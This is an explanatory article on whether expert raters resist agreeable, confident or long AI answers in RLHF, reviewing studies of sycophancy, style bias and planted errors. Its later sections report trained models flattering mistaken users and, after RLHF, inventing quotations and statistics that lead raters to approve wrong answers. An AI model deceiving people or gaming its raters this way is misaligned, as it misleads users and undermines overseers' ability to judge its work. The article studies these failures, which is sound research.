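# Do expert raters resist agreeable and confident AI answers?

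## The question and how a rater's resistance is measured

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely partly on human raters to decide which answers are good. A rater usually reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train language models, the programs that write the answers, and to compare finished models. For some years the typical rater was a crowdworker, someone paid per task through an online platform and not required to know the subject. Developers now also hire physicians, lawyers, engineers and scientists as raters.

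Some of the mistakes raters make are predictable. They can prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked, sounds certain, or is long and well formatted, whether or not it is right. Training on such preferences tends to produce more answers with those traits. Hiring experts looks like a natural remedy, since someone who knows the subject should be harder to impress. But experts can easily do better than lay raters and still not do well enough for a developer to train safely on their choices, so both need to be measured.

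### From a vote to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method in its title, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data, which record which answer a rater judged better, and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single numerical score for any answer. In the last step, developers sample new answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this step and scores answers that no person has read.

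A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects votes to scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't check whether the winning answer was true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and calls preference data both the strength and the weakness of RLHF.

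Much of this labour now comes from professionals. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe start-ups that contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade AI models' answers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. At these prices, it matters whether a professional's vote is better than a crowdworker's, and in what respect.

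### The crowdworker experiment of 2023

Part of the case against lay raters comes from an experiment on models that are now several generations old. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one of the researchers checked. They turned each misconception into a message in which a user states the mistaken belief and asks for a comment.

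Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest group and "The sun is yellow when viewed from space" was in the hardest. For each misconception, they prepared one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To produce the agreeing answer, they prompted a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In their published example about the sun, the agreeing answer claims that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white, while the truthful answer explains that the atmosphere scatters blue light.

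Crowdworkers who had passed two rounds of screening then saw the user's message with both answers and said which was better. They received minimal instructions but were told not to check facts with outside sources. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 votes. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make the votes more reliable.

The crowdworkers tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions grew harder. The paper reports this only in a chart, and the highest mark on its axis is 40%, so even on hard misconceptions the crowdworkers seem to have chosen the truthful answer more often than the agreeing one. In the same paper, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions, a figure that is easy to mistake for a human error rate.

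Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". The remedies they list are tools that assist the rater, debate between models, and pooling the votes of more people, and these mostly address the lack of aid rather than the lack of expertise. Their experiment had no expert raters, so it gives no direct evidence that experts would have done better. It also did not let the crowdworkers look things up, which any careful professional would want to do.

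Two features of the materials limit what can be concluded from the difficulty result. The scale is based on Claude 2's uncertainty rather than a person's, and Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the eight levels differ by tiny amounts. Some of the hardest items are also open to dispute. The list counts "Learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking" as a misconception, but a crowdworker who agreed with it hardly made the same error as one who accepted the story about NASA's filters. The researchers warned that some of the statements may be true and called the dataset a proof of concept.

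### Who counts as an expert

In studies of raters, "expert" can refer to at least three kinds of people. In some studies, experts are working professionals who judge answers in their own field, such as an oncologist reading an answer about chemotherapy. In others, they are people with a degree in any subject, whether or not it relates to the answer. In still others, they are the study's own authors, who label a sample of the material and treat their labels as the standard for everyone else.

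The oncologist is a domain expert, meaning a rater with professional or graduate training in the subject of the answer. A rater with a degree may or may not be one. Someone with a doctorate in history has practice in reading sources and perhaps a habit of suspicion, but the degree does not qualify them to judge whether a drug dose is right. Authors are a more awkward case, even when they have the training, because they usually know which answers contain a planted error and which cue the experiment is about. If they avoid the error, that shows little about their resistance to the cue.

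The commercial market blurs the same distinctions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Lambert writes that "professional workforces" now generate the data for the most popular models, but the phrase could mean surgeons or people who rate answers for a living. So when a laboratory says that experts labelled its data, readers learn little unless they also know what those people were experts in.

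### Agreement, assertiveness and apparent thoroughness

The agreeing answers in the 2023 experiment also stated falsehoods confidently and gave detailed explanations. A crowdworker who voted for one may have been responding to the agreement, the confidence, or the detail, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a belief that the user has expressed, and separates it from other rater biases that a reward model can absorb. Agreement depends on the question as well as the answer, so the same paragraph on the dangers of vaccines can flatter one user and contradict another. Assertiveness is how certain an answer sounds, whether or not it is accurate, and depends only on the answer's wording. Apparent thoroughness comes from surface features, such as length, headings, lists and number of citations, which a writer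 can change without affecting whether the answer is right.

Sharma and colleagues kept such properties apart in another part of their paper, where they had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs, authoritativeness and rigour each had a separate entry, and under some conditions authoritativeness predicted votes better than agreement did. (How far public preference data reward agreement at all depends on the dataset and on whether the user was right, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).)

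There is no reason to expect expertise to protect raters equally well against all three cues. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why a rater might favour an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The rater may share the mistake, or may know better but still like an answer that feels supportive and saves the user's face. Training in the subject should help with shared mistakes, but it is hard to see why it would make a supportive answer much less appealing. Thoroughness poses a different difficulty because professionals often have good reason to want detail, such as a contraindication that a shorter answer leaves out. So a study that finds lawyers unmoved by formatting does not show how they would treat a confident error, nor does a study of confident errors show how they would treat flattery.

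It also matters who wrote the question. If the rater wrote it, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater, and the rater shares any mistaken belief the user holds. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labelling does, but they have not tested it. Lambert lists the same issue among the open questions in data collection and credits it to the researcher John Schulman. It applies to experts too, since a specialist who asks about a pet theory and then grades the answers is also a user with a stated belief.

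### Putting a number on the pull of a surface feature

Votes collected in the ordinary way can give an estimate of how strongly a surface feature attracts raters. The standard method comes from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a free public website on which anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its operators rank the models with the Bradley-Terry formula (they formerly called the results Elo scores), giving every model one number for its strength. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

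P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + g × feature difference)

The feature difference is how much more of a surface feature answer A has than answer B, such as how much longer it is. The style coefficient, g, is the weight of that feature in the votes after adjusting for the strength of the two models. The fit can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary from question to question. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes the extra wins to g.

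As a hypothetical example, suppose models A and B are equally strong and A's answer has one more unit of the feature than B's. If the coefficient g is 0.4, A wins with probability sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%. If g is 0.1, A wins 52.5% of the time, and if g is 0, the feature has no effect and A wins half the time. At g = 0.4, a model that is 0.4 points weaker than its rival could also win half the time by adding one unit of the feature to every answer.

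Researchers choose what counts as one unit of a feature. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) is then about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. A coefficient of 0.4 for crowdworkers in one study can therefore be compared with 0.1 for physicians in another only if both studies scaled the feature in the same way and put the same other features into the formula.

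On the public site, length had the largest effect of any style factor, well ahead of headings, bold type and lists. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and to positive or negative tone. In principle, any cue that someone can count or grade can have its own coefficient.

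Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it analyzes votes as they come, without an experiment. Length may go together with quality. For example, an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step is longer than a bare conclusion and may also be more correct. Adjusting for each model's average strength does not remove this problem, because quality also varies among a single model's answers. A positive length coefficient among physicians could therefore mean that they favor length itself or that the longer answers contained better medicine. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that changes a feature such as length while keeping the content the same.

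A low coefficient is no proof of good judgement either. A rater who tossed a coin would have a style coefficient of zero.

### Better than crowdworkers, and good enough

A second invented example combines the pull of style with the recognition of errors. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the wrong answer always has two more units of some surface feature. For crowdworkers, let correctness be worth 1 point and each unit of the feature be worth g = 0.4 points. The right answer then leads by 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 points and wins 55% of the votes.

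| Invented raters | Worth of correctness | Style coefficient g | Votes for the right answer | Wrong labels in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1 | 0.4 | 55% | 450 |
| Experts, less swayed by style | 1 | 0.1 | 69% | 310 |
| Experts, not swayed by style at all | 1 | 0 | 73% | 269 |
| Experts, less swayed and better at spotting errors | 2 | 0.1 | 86% | 142 |

The experts in the second row have a quarter of the crowdworkers' style coefficient and make 140 fewer errors. This is relative resistance, which a study can establish by comparing two groups of raters. But the experts still put the wrong answer first in 310 of 1,000 pairs. Their resistance is sufficient only if a developer can accept that error rate, which can't be determined by comparing them with crowdworkers. In the third row, removing the influence of style entirely prevents only another 41 errors, because most of the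 remaining errors come from failing to see which answer is right.

The effect of wrong labels depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are, since training can tolerate scattered errors. If 69% of experts choose the right answer in every pair, the reward model will score the right answer higher in every pair, and the language model will move in the right direction. If instead the experts agree on the wrong answer in the same 310 pairs, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher in those pairs, and hiring more experts of the same kind will only reinforce the error. In the 2023 experiment, the crowdworkers did worse on the harder misconceptions, which suggests that errors do cluster.

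Shapira and colleagues turn this into a condition. They consider questions in which the user has signalled a false belief, and compare the average score of agreeing answers with that of correcting answers. If agreeing answers score higher, light training against the reward model makes the language model more sycophantic; if they score lower, less. Assuming the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the sign of the gap depends on one feature of the votes, the average log-odds by which raters favour agreement over correction. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an even split counts as zero.)

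Their formula for the trained model shows that a small lean among raters can produce a much larger one in the model. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(β × gap), where β stands for how hard the developer optimises and the gap is the difference in score between agreeing and correcting answers. For simplicity, all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another. If the untrained model agrees with the mistaken user half the time and raters lean 55 to 45 towards agreement, the gap is 0.2, and with β = 5 the trained model agrees 73% of the time. If experts lean only 52.5 to 47.5, the gap halves, but the trained model still agrees 62% of the time. On this account, resistance prevents the drift towards agreement only when the raters' lean reaches zero or goes the other way.

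The condition concerns average log-odds, so raters can prefer the correction in most pairs and still fail to meet it. Suppose the correction narrowly wins nine pairs out of ten, with 55% of the votes in each, and a very persuasive agreeing answer wins the tenth with 95%. The log-odds from the nine narrow wins add up to 1.8 in favour of correction, and those from the one heavy loss are 2.9 against it, so the reward model will on average score agreement higher. Experts who are usually right but occasionally all fooled together could produce this pattern. The danger grows with harder optimisation, because a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can then decide the outcome.

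Shapira and colleagues also used existing reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues had earlier compared Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, with an ideal judge that always picks a truthful answer if there is one. Each selected from 4,096 answers per misconception, written by a model prompted to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

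## Answers altered in tone or seeded with errors

Experimenters can separate the effect of style from that of quality by altering the answers, either by asking a model to change the tone or by planting an error and checking who notices. Two research teams did this in 2023, and both compared crowdworkers with people they called experts. Neither team's experts were professionals judging their own subject, so the results apply only loosely to the physicians and lawyers whom developers now hire.

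### Cautious and authoritative answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, suspected that readers are more likely to believe a statement when the writer sounds sure of it. They gave five language models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, describing a product, and explaining how to do something. Most requests included one of four extra instructions, which the raters never saw: to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; to use simple language; or to use complex language. The remaining requests had no extra instruction and served as a baseline.

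Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of the models' 1,500 answers. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the answers for a list of possible errors, with instructions to verify facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third group rated how assertive and how complex the answers were.

Changing an answer's tone might also change its content, so Hosking and colleagues needed to know how many errors the answers really contained. They labelled 300 answers for each type of error themselves and called the results "expert" annotations (their quotation marks). The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

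| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught 57% of those in the cautious answers, 21% in the unaltered ones and 9% in the authoritative ones. Permission to look things up didn't save them. (The crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues tested on misconceptions had no such permission.)

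The researchers' percentages come from small samples. The 300 answers were split evenly across five versions, which gives 60 of each, and fewer after refusals are removed. The 24.6% is consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57, and the 12.5% with six out of 48, so the apparent rise in true errors could be chance. Even without that rise, the crowdworkers seem to have misjudged the answers, because they found far fewer errors in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones. That gap would be justified only if the authoritative answers were much more accurate.

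It is harder to say how much of this the tone itself caused. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer factual claims. Fewer claims are easier to check, whatever the tone. The cautious instruction also made some answers worse. When asked about sloe gin, one model replied that it knew little about the subject and explained ordinary gin instead.

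This complicates the paper's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation doesn't come from individuals giving similar scores to both. But the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a reader may find an answer persuasive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues leave open which causes which. The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Authoritative answers scored slightly above the baseline for quality, and cautious ones scored lowest.

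An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone could affect judgements about facts. The researchers showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question and told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although the mismatch had not made the facts any less true. They seem to have formed a general impression first and filled in the details to match. In the same experiment, refusing a request lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did, so a single preference score can hide the factual errors that a developer most needs to find.

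### Why the researchers' labels cannot test experts

The table cannot show whether the researchers, as experts, resisted the authoritative tone better than the crowdworkers did, because the researchers' own labels served as the truth. They therefore have no errors at any level of assertiveness, even if the tone swayed their judgement.

If the authoritative tone also fooled them and they missed a third of the factual errors in those answers, the true error rate would be about 37%, but the published figure would still be 24.6%. The data alone would not reveal the missed errors, so detecting them would require an independent record, such as a list of errors planted beforehand.

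The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the researchers knew which cue they were testing and may have searched harder for errors in confident-sounding answers. Hosking and colleagues say that the labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings" and offer them only as a useful estimate.

Even perfect labels would not show what expertise contributes. The researchers were checking a sample for their own study, while the crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. With the same time and motive, a crowdworker might have found as many errors. The researchers had a background in language processing, so they were not domain experts in most of what they checked, which included answers about liqueurs and consumer products. The paper suggests that trained and well-motivated raters would reduce the problem, which is plausible, but the experiment did not include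 any.

### Twelve versions of the same answer

Planted errors remove the circularity, because the experimenter knows where they are. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 versions each. The versions covered six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. The six kinds were correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, correct but with spelling mistakes, and correct but with bad grammar. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

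Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were hard to overlook. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a practice called "Floga", which combines yoga with playing the flute.

Wu and Aji paired every version with every other version in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 people in the United States judged them all on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Wu and Aji then gave 200 of the comparisons to 20 people they call experts. To qualify, these raters needed a master's degree or higher, in any subject, from an English-speaking country, so they are better described as graduates than as domain experts.

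Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of two versions, the expected share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Each version starts with an Elo rating of 1000. After a comparison, its rating changes by 32 × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A version gains a lot from an unexpected win and little from an expected one. Because the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation in 10,000 random orders. The formula for the expected result is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward-model score.

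The difference between two answers' ratings gives the share of votes each would be expected to win against the other. Among crowdworkers, the long answer with major errors was rated 1025 and the short correct answer 970. The 55-point difference gives the long answer an expected share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−55/400)), or 58%. Among graduates, the ratings were 892 and 1029, which gives the long answer 31%. The other rows below use the same calculation.

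| Share of votes for the first answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Long with major errors, against short and correct | 58% | 31% |
| Long with several minor errors, against short and correct | 59% | 49% |
| Long with one minor error, against short and correct | 65% | 65% |
| Long and correct, against short and correct | 67% | 68% |
| Long and correct, against long with major errors | 59% | 83% |
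| Long and correct, against long with one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Long, correct and ungrammatical, against long with major errors | 49% | 78% |

The graduates were much better than the crowdworkers at rejecting gross falsehoods. They preferred a true answer in broken English to a fluent false one 78% of the time, while the crowdworkers were evenly split. But a single minor error barely reduced how often either group chose an answer, and when both answers were correct, the graduates favoured the longer one as strongly as the crowdworkers did. Their advantage came only from spotting large errors. In Wu and Aji's tally of choices by length, the graduates were the least drawn to long answers of all the judges, but that tally covers all pairs, including those in which the long answer was plainly wrong.

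A reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' votes would score the long answer with major errors 0.3 points above the short correct one, while a model fitted to the graduates' votes would score it 0.8 points below. A developer who paid for graduates would therefore train toward the correct answer instead of the one with major errors. If the long answer had one minor error, both reward models would score it about 0.6 points higher than the short one, so paying extra for graduates would make no difference.

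Preferring the long answer with one minor error can be reasonable, since another 50 words may hold enough good advice to outweigh a wrong number. But Wu and Aji also had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and extra advice shouldn't make up for an error when only accuracy is being judged. The graduates' accuracy ratings still imply that the long answer with one minor error would beat the short, entirely correct one 57% of the time, against 59% for the crowdworkers. On helpfulness, length mattered more to the graduates, who would choose a long correct answer over a short correct one 79% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowdworkers.

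### How much weight 200 comparisons can bear

The crowdworkers' ratings are based on 880 comparisons for each version, and the graduates' on about 33. With only about 33 comparisons, chance alone would typically shift a version's share of wins by eight or nine percentage points. Wu and Aji defend the sample by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player. That may be enough to separate strong versions from weak ones, but the individual percentages are still imprecise. The graduates' 65% in the third row could easily reflect a true value of 55% or 75%. Their 83% against gross errors is far enough from the crowdworkers' 59% that the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

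Most of the graduates' figures are also indirect. Twelve versions make 66 pairings, so each pairing came up about three times among the 200 comparisons. The 31% therefore mainly reflects how each of the two versions did against all the others. The graduates' ratings are probably too close together, because each rating starts at 1000 and needs many comparisons to settle. Their real preferences, both for and against a version, may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

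Low agreement between the crowdworkers and the graduates adds to the doubt. Wu and Aji measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.08. Some disagreement was inevitable because many pairs had no obvious winner, such as a misspelt answer against one with an invented name. But the graduates may also have been inconsistent among themselves. The 200 comparisons were split among 20 graduates, ten each, so no two judged the same one and their consistency can't be checked. As a group they also tended to favour whichever answer came second, a bias unrelated to quality.

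The experiment's main limitation is its choice of questions. Wu and Aji started with 80 and dropped those on mathematics, programming and numerical estimation, so that differences in the raters' abilities would not affect the results. That is reasonable in a study of answers, but it removes the questions on which expertise would matter. Rejecting ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress, for example, does not require a master's degree, and a crowdworker who accepted it was more likely hurrying than ignorant. The graduates took about two minutes over each comparison, while the crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before they could submit a vote. The difference between the groups' ratings may be largely due to how carefully they worked.

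### The same reasoning in more confident words

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed only the words that express certainty, whereas Hosking and colleagues had changed the whole answer when they changed its tone. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Some of this reasoning was sound, and some had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. They then added hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", added confident expressions such as "definitely" and "without doubt", or kept the original wording.

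The participants were 800 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each saw one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed with the tone.

These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because they are all lower than 58%, the average for the three flawed kinds (39%, 69% and 66%). Workers also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and these were false alarms. Part of the drop under a confident tone could therefore be a general reluctance to report errors, real or imagined. But Park and colleagues found that the drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that workers also overlooked some real flaws.

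The verdict mattered more than the tone. Workers caught 55% of the contradictions when the model's verdict matched the dataset's label and 82% when it didn't. They also reported errors in 27% of sound explanations that led to an unpopular verdict, but in only 4% of those that led to the expected one. People apparently look for faults in reasoning when they dislike its conclusion. A rater who shares a user's mistaken belief would likewise be less critical of an answer that agrees with it.

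We don't know how trained readers would have done. Park and colleagues did not measure domain expertise in any detail, and it's hard to say what training would make someone an expert on everyday morals.

In a later study of lay readers, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), tone had little influence on whether people would follow a medical chatbot's advice. The 115 participants, from a recruitment platform, saw 15 exchanges with the chatbot, some confident and some tentative. But they tended to find the chatbot confident however it was worded, so the tentative versions may not have come across as tentative. The exchanges also varied in accuracy and disclaimers, but didn't cover every combination. The study is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, and it hardly counts against the larger experiment.

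### Trained readers in related experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2023 experiments with professionals rating AI answers in their own field. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had crowdworkers label texts while seeing a model's suggestions, and it leaves to future work the similar question of whether domain experts would rely less on the suggestions. Four other studies, two on wording and two on finding errors, are similar enough to give some indication of how professionals would respond.

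In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects credibility among 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Participants rated the credibility of 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals on a five-point scale. They saw each conclusion as a flat statement (such as statins reduce the risk of heart attacks), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

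Hedging lowered credibility ratings by 0.14 points, averaged across all readers and two chatbots that also gave ratings. The drop was 0.08 points smaller among psychologists than among laypeople, and 0.06 points smaller among biomedical researchers, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups may still have reacted differently, because the margin of error for psychologists was about 0.11 points, so the effect on their ratings could have been close to zero.

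The specialists were more sceptical than laypeople in general, rating the flat statements less credible by 0.22 points among psychologists and 0.24 among biomedical researchers. They also gave relatively more credit to statements in the past tense, which limits a finding to the people studied, but there is no firm sign that they did the same for statements with "might". All the statements came from published research and none had a planted error, so the study can't show whether a confident tone makes specialists miss mistakes.

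In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to an invented crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest the police far more often when the man in crisis was Black or Muslim. The advice was an instruction for some participants (the model "thinks you should call for police help") and only a flag for risk of violence for others.

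The clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when the biased model's output instructed them to call as when it didn't, and the non-experts' odds were 3.8 times as high. When the output only flagged a risk, neither group followed it. Adam and colleagues concluded that clinical expertise did not significantly reduce the bias that the instructions produced. However, the participants were deciding what to do rather than grading an answer, and whether to call the police is only partly a medical question.

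Programming offers a firmer standard because researchers can plant a bug in working code and know it is there. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the reviewers were contractors typical of those who worked on ChatGPT, and they spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' domain knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the tasks. If they are right, more specialised reviewers would help, but less than fuller reviews from the existing ones.

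Real errors proved hard to catch as well. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants rated ChatGPT's answers to programming questions alongside answers written by people. They could skip unfamiliar topics, search the web and run the code, and all of them tested at least some of it. They still failed to spot 39% of the wrong answers. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. There was no statistically significant link between knowing the topic and catching the errors, but a study with 12 people and 56 pairs of answers could easily have missed one. Each participant also had only 20 minutes, enough for about five questions.

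## Skilled raters working against the clock

The programmers in the Stack Overflow study had about four minutes for each question, and Wu and Aji's graduates took about two. With so little time, raters may miss errors they are able to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited people with relevant skills, gave them three or ten minutes to judge each answer, and compared their mistakes on answers from models before and after RLHF. The models were small and are several generations old, so the figures don't describe today's assistants.

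### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks whose answers they could check automatically. For reading, they used questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) about stories and magazine articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. They kept the right answer to each question and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, and counted a program as right only if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

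They trained the reading model with two rewards, one from a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other from a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they simulated the reward. In a pilot, their programmers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the simulated reward gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched the programmers' later verdicts better (a correlation of 0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as well as one programmer's verdicts matched another's (0.63).

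### The raters and their limits

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After each person had judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dismissed people who were often wrong, especially those who always agreed with the model's arguments, leaving 35. For programming, they hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. After ten practice programs, they dismissed students who cheated or wrote careless tests, leaving ten.

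"Skilled" describes these raters more accurately than "expert", the paper's term, because the stories required no specialist knowledge and the programmers were still at college. But the raters were screened, so their results are better evidence of what capable raters can do than crowdworkers' results would be.

Readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could see the full text. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

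Raters earned more for correct judgements, up to $3 for reading and $9 for programming. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn $2 by admitting it, but $5 on average by guessing and claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. The same scheme applied to answers from before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the change between them.

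| | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right. The paper's summary reports rises of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often on both tasks. The models' correctness hardly improved. After training with the task-specific reward, raters' judgements on the reading task were right only 41.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

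Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting. Each percentage could therefore be off by around ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain rises this large. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two settings and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people did not cause the rises. The result for programmers only just reached statistical significance because there were so few of them.

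The raters also kept trying after RLHF, and both groups worked close to their time limits. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong answers won approval

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but what the untrained version made up was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the trained model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases, the trained model quoted real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer, which is harder to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it.

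The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, and the faults in its reasoning about cause and effect were less obvious. The untrained version sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject it.

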